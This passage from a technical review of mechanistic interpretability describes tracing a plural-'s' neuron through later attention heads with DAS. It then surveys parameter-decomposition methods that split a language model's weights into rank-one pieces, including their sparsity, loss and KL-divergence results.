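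Next, she traces the effect to two later attention heads. The effect disappears when she keeps the information they receive from the subject at its base-run value. In ordinary runs on regular plurals, setting the neuron to its singular value makes "are" less likely, and the change again passes through these two heads. The model therefore uses the neuron when choosing verbs.

Finally, she trains DAS on the residual stream with both regular and irregular plurals. The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the vector that the neuron writes, and patching it works for "mice" and leaves "glass" singular. The evidence now supports a narrower claim that the neuron detects a final "s" and contributes to a number signal that later heads use. The DAS direction is a better candidate for the number variable, but it needs its own checks, including a plane test for the problem that Sutter,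 Yao and colleagues found.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid choosing an activation basis by dividing up the model's weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that activation-based methods have not produced a canonical set of parts and that training encodes a model's mechanisms in its weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses less memory than the first version of the method because it splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. A second network learns which of these matrices are necessary for each input. The matrices must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for each input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. The last requirement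 rules out a trivial solution with a separate, made-up matrix for every input.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. To make the last requirement stricter, they searched during training for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. The result had about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Some attention pieces spanned several heads. Editing a single piece changed how the model predicted emoticons.

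With all four MLPs replaced, the decomposition gave a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objective. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the whole model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. With a longer search for damaging combinations, the KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40 after 320. Some pieces labelled as unneeded can therefore still change the output drastically when removed together.

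*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. Both versions still rely on assumptions about what counts as a part. Rank-one pieces have reading and writing directions, and the researcher's definitions of "simple" and "needed" partly determine which directions the method finds.
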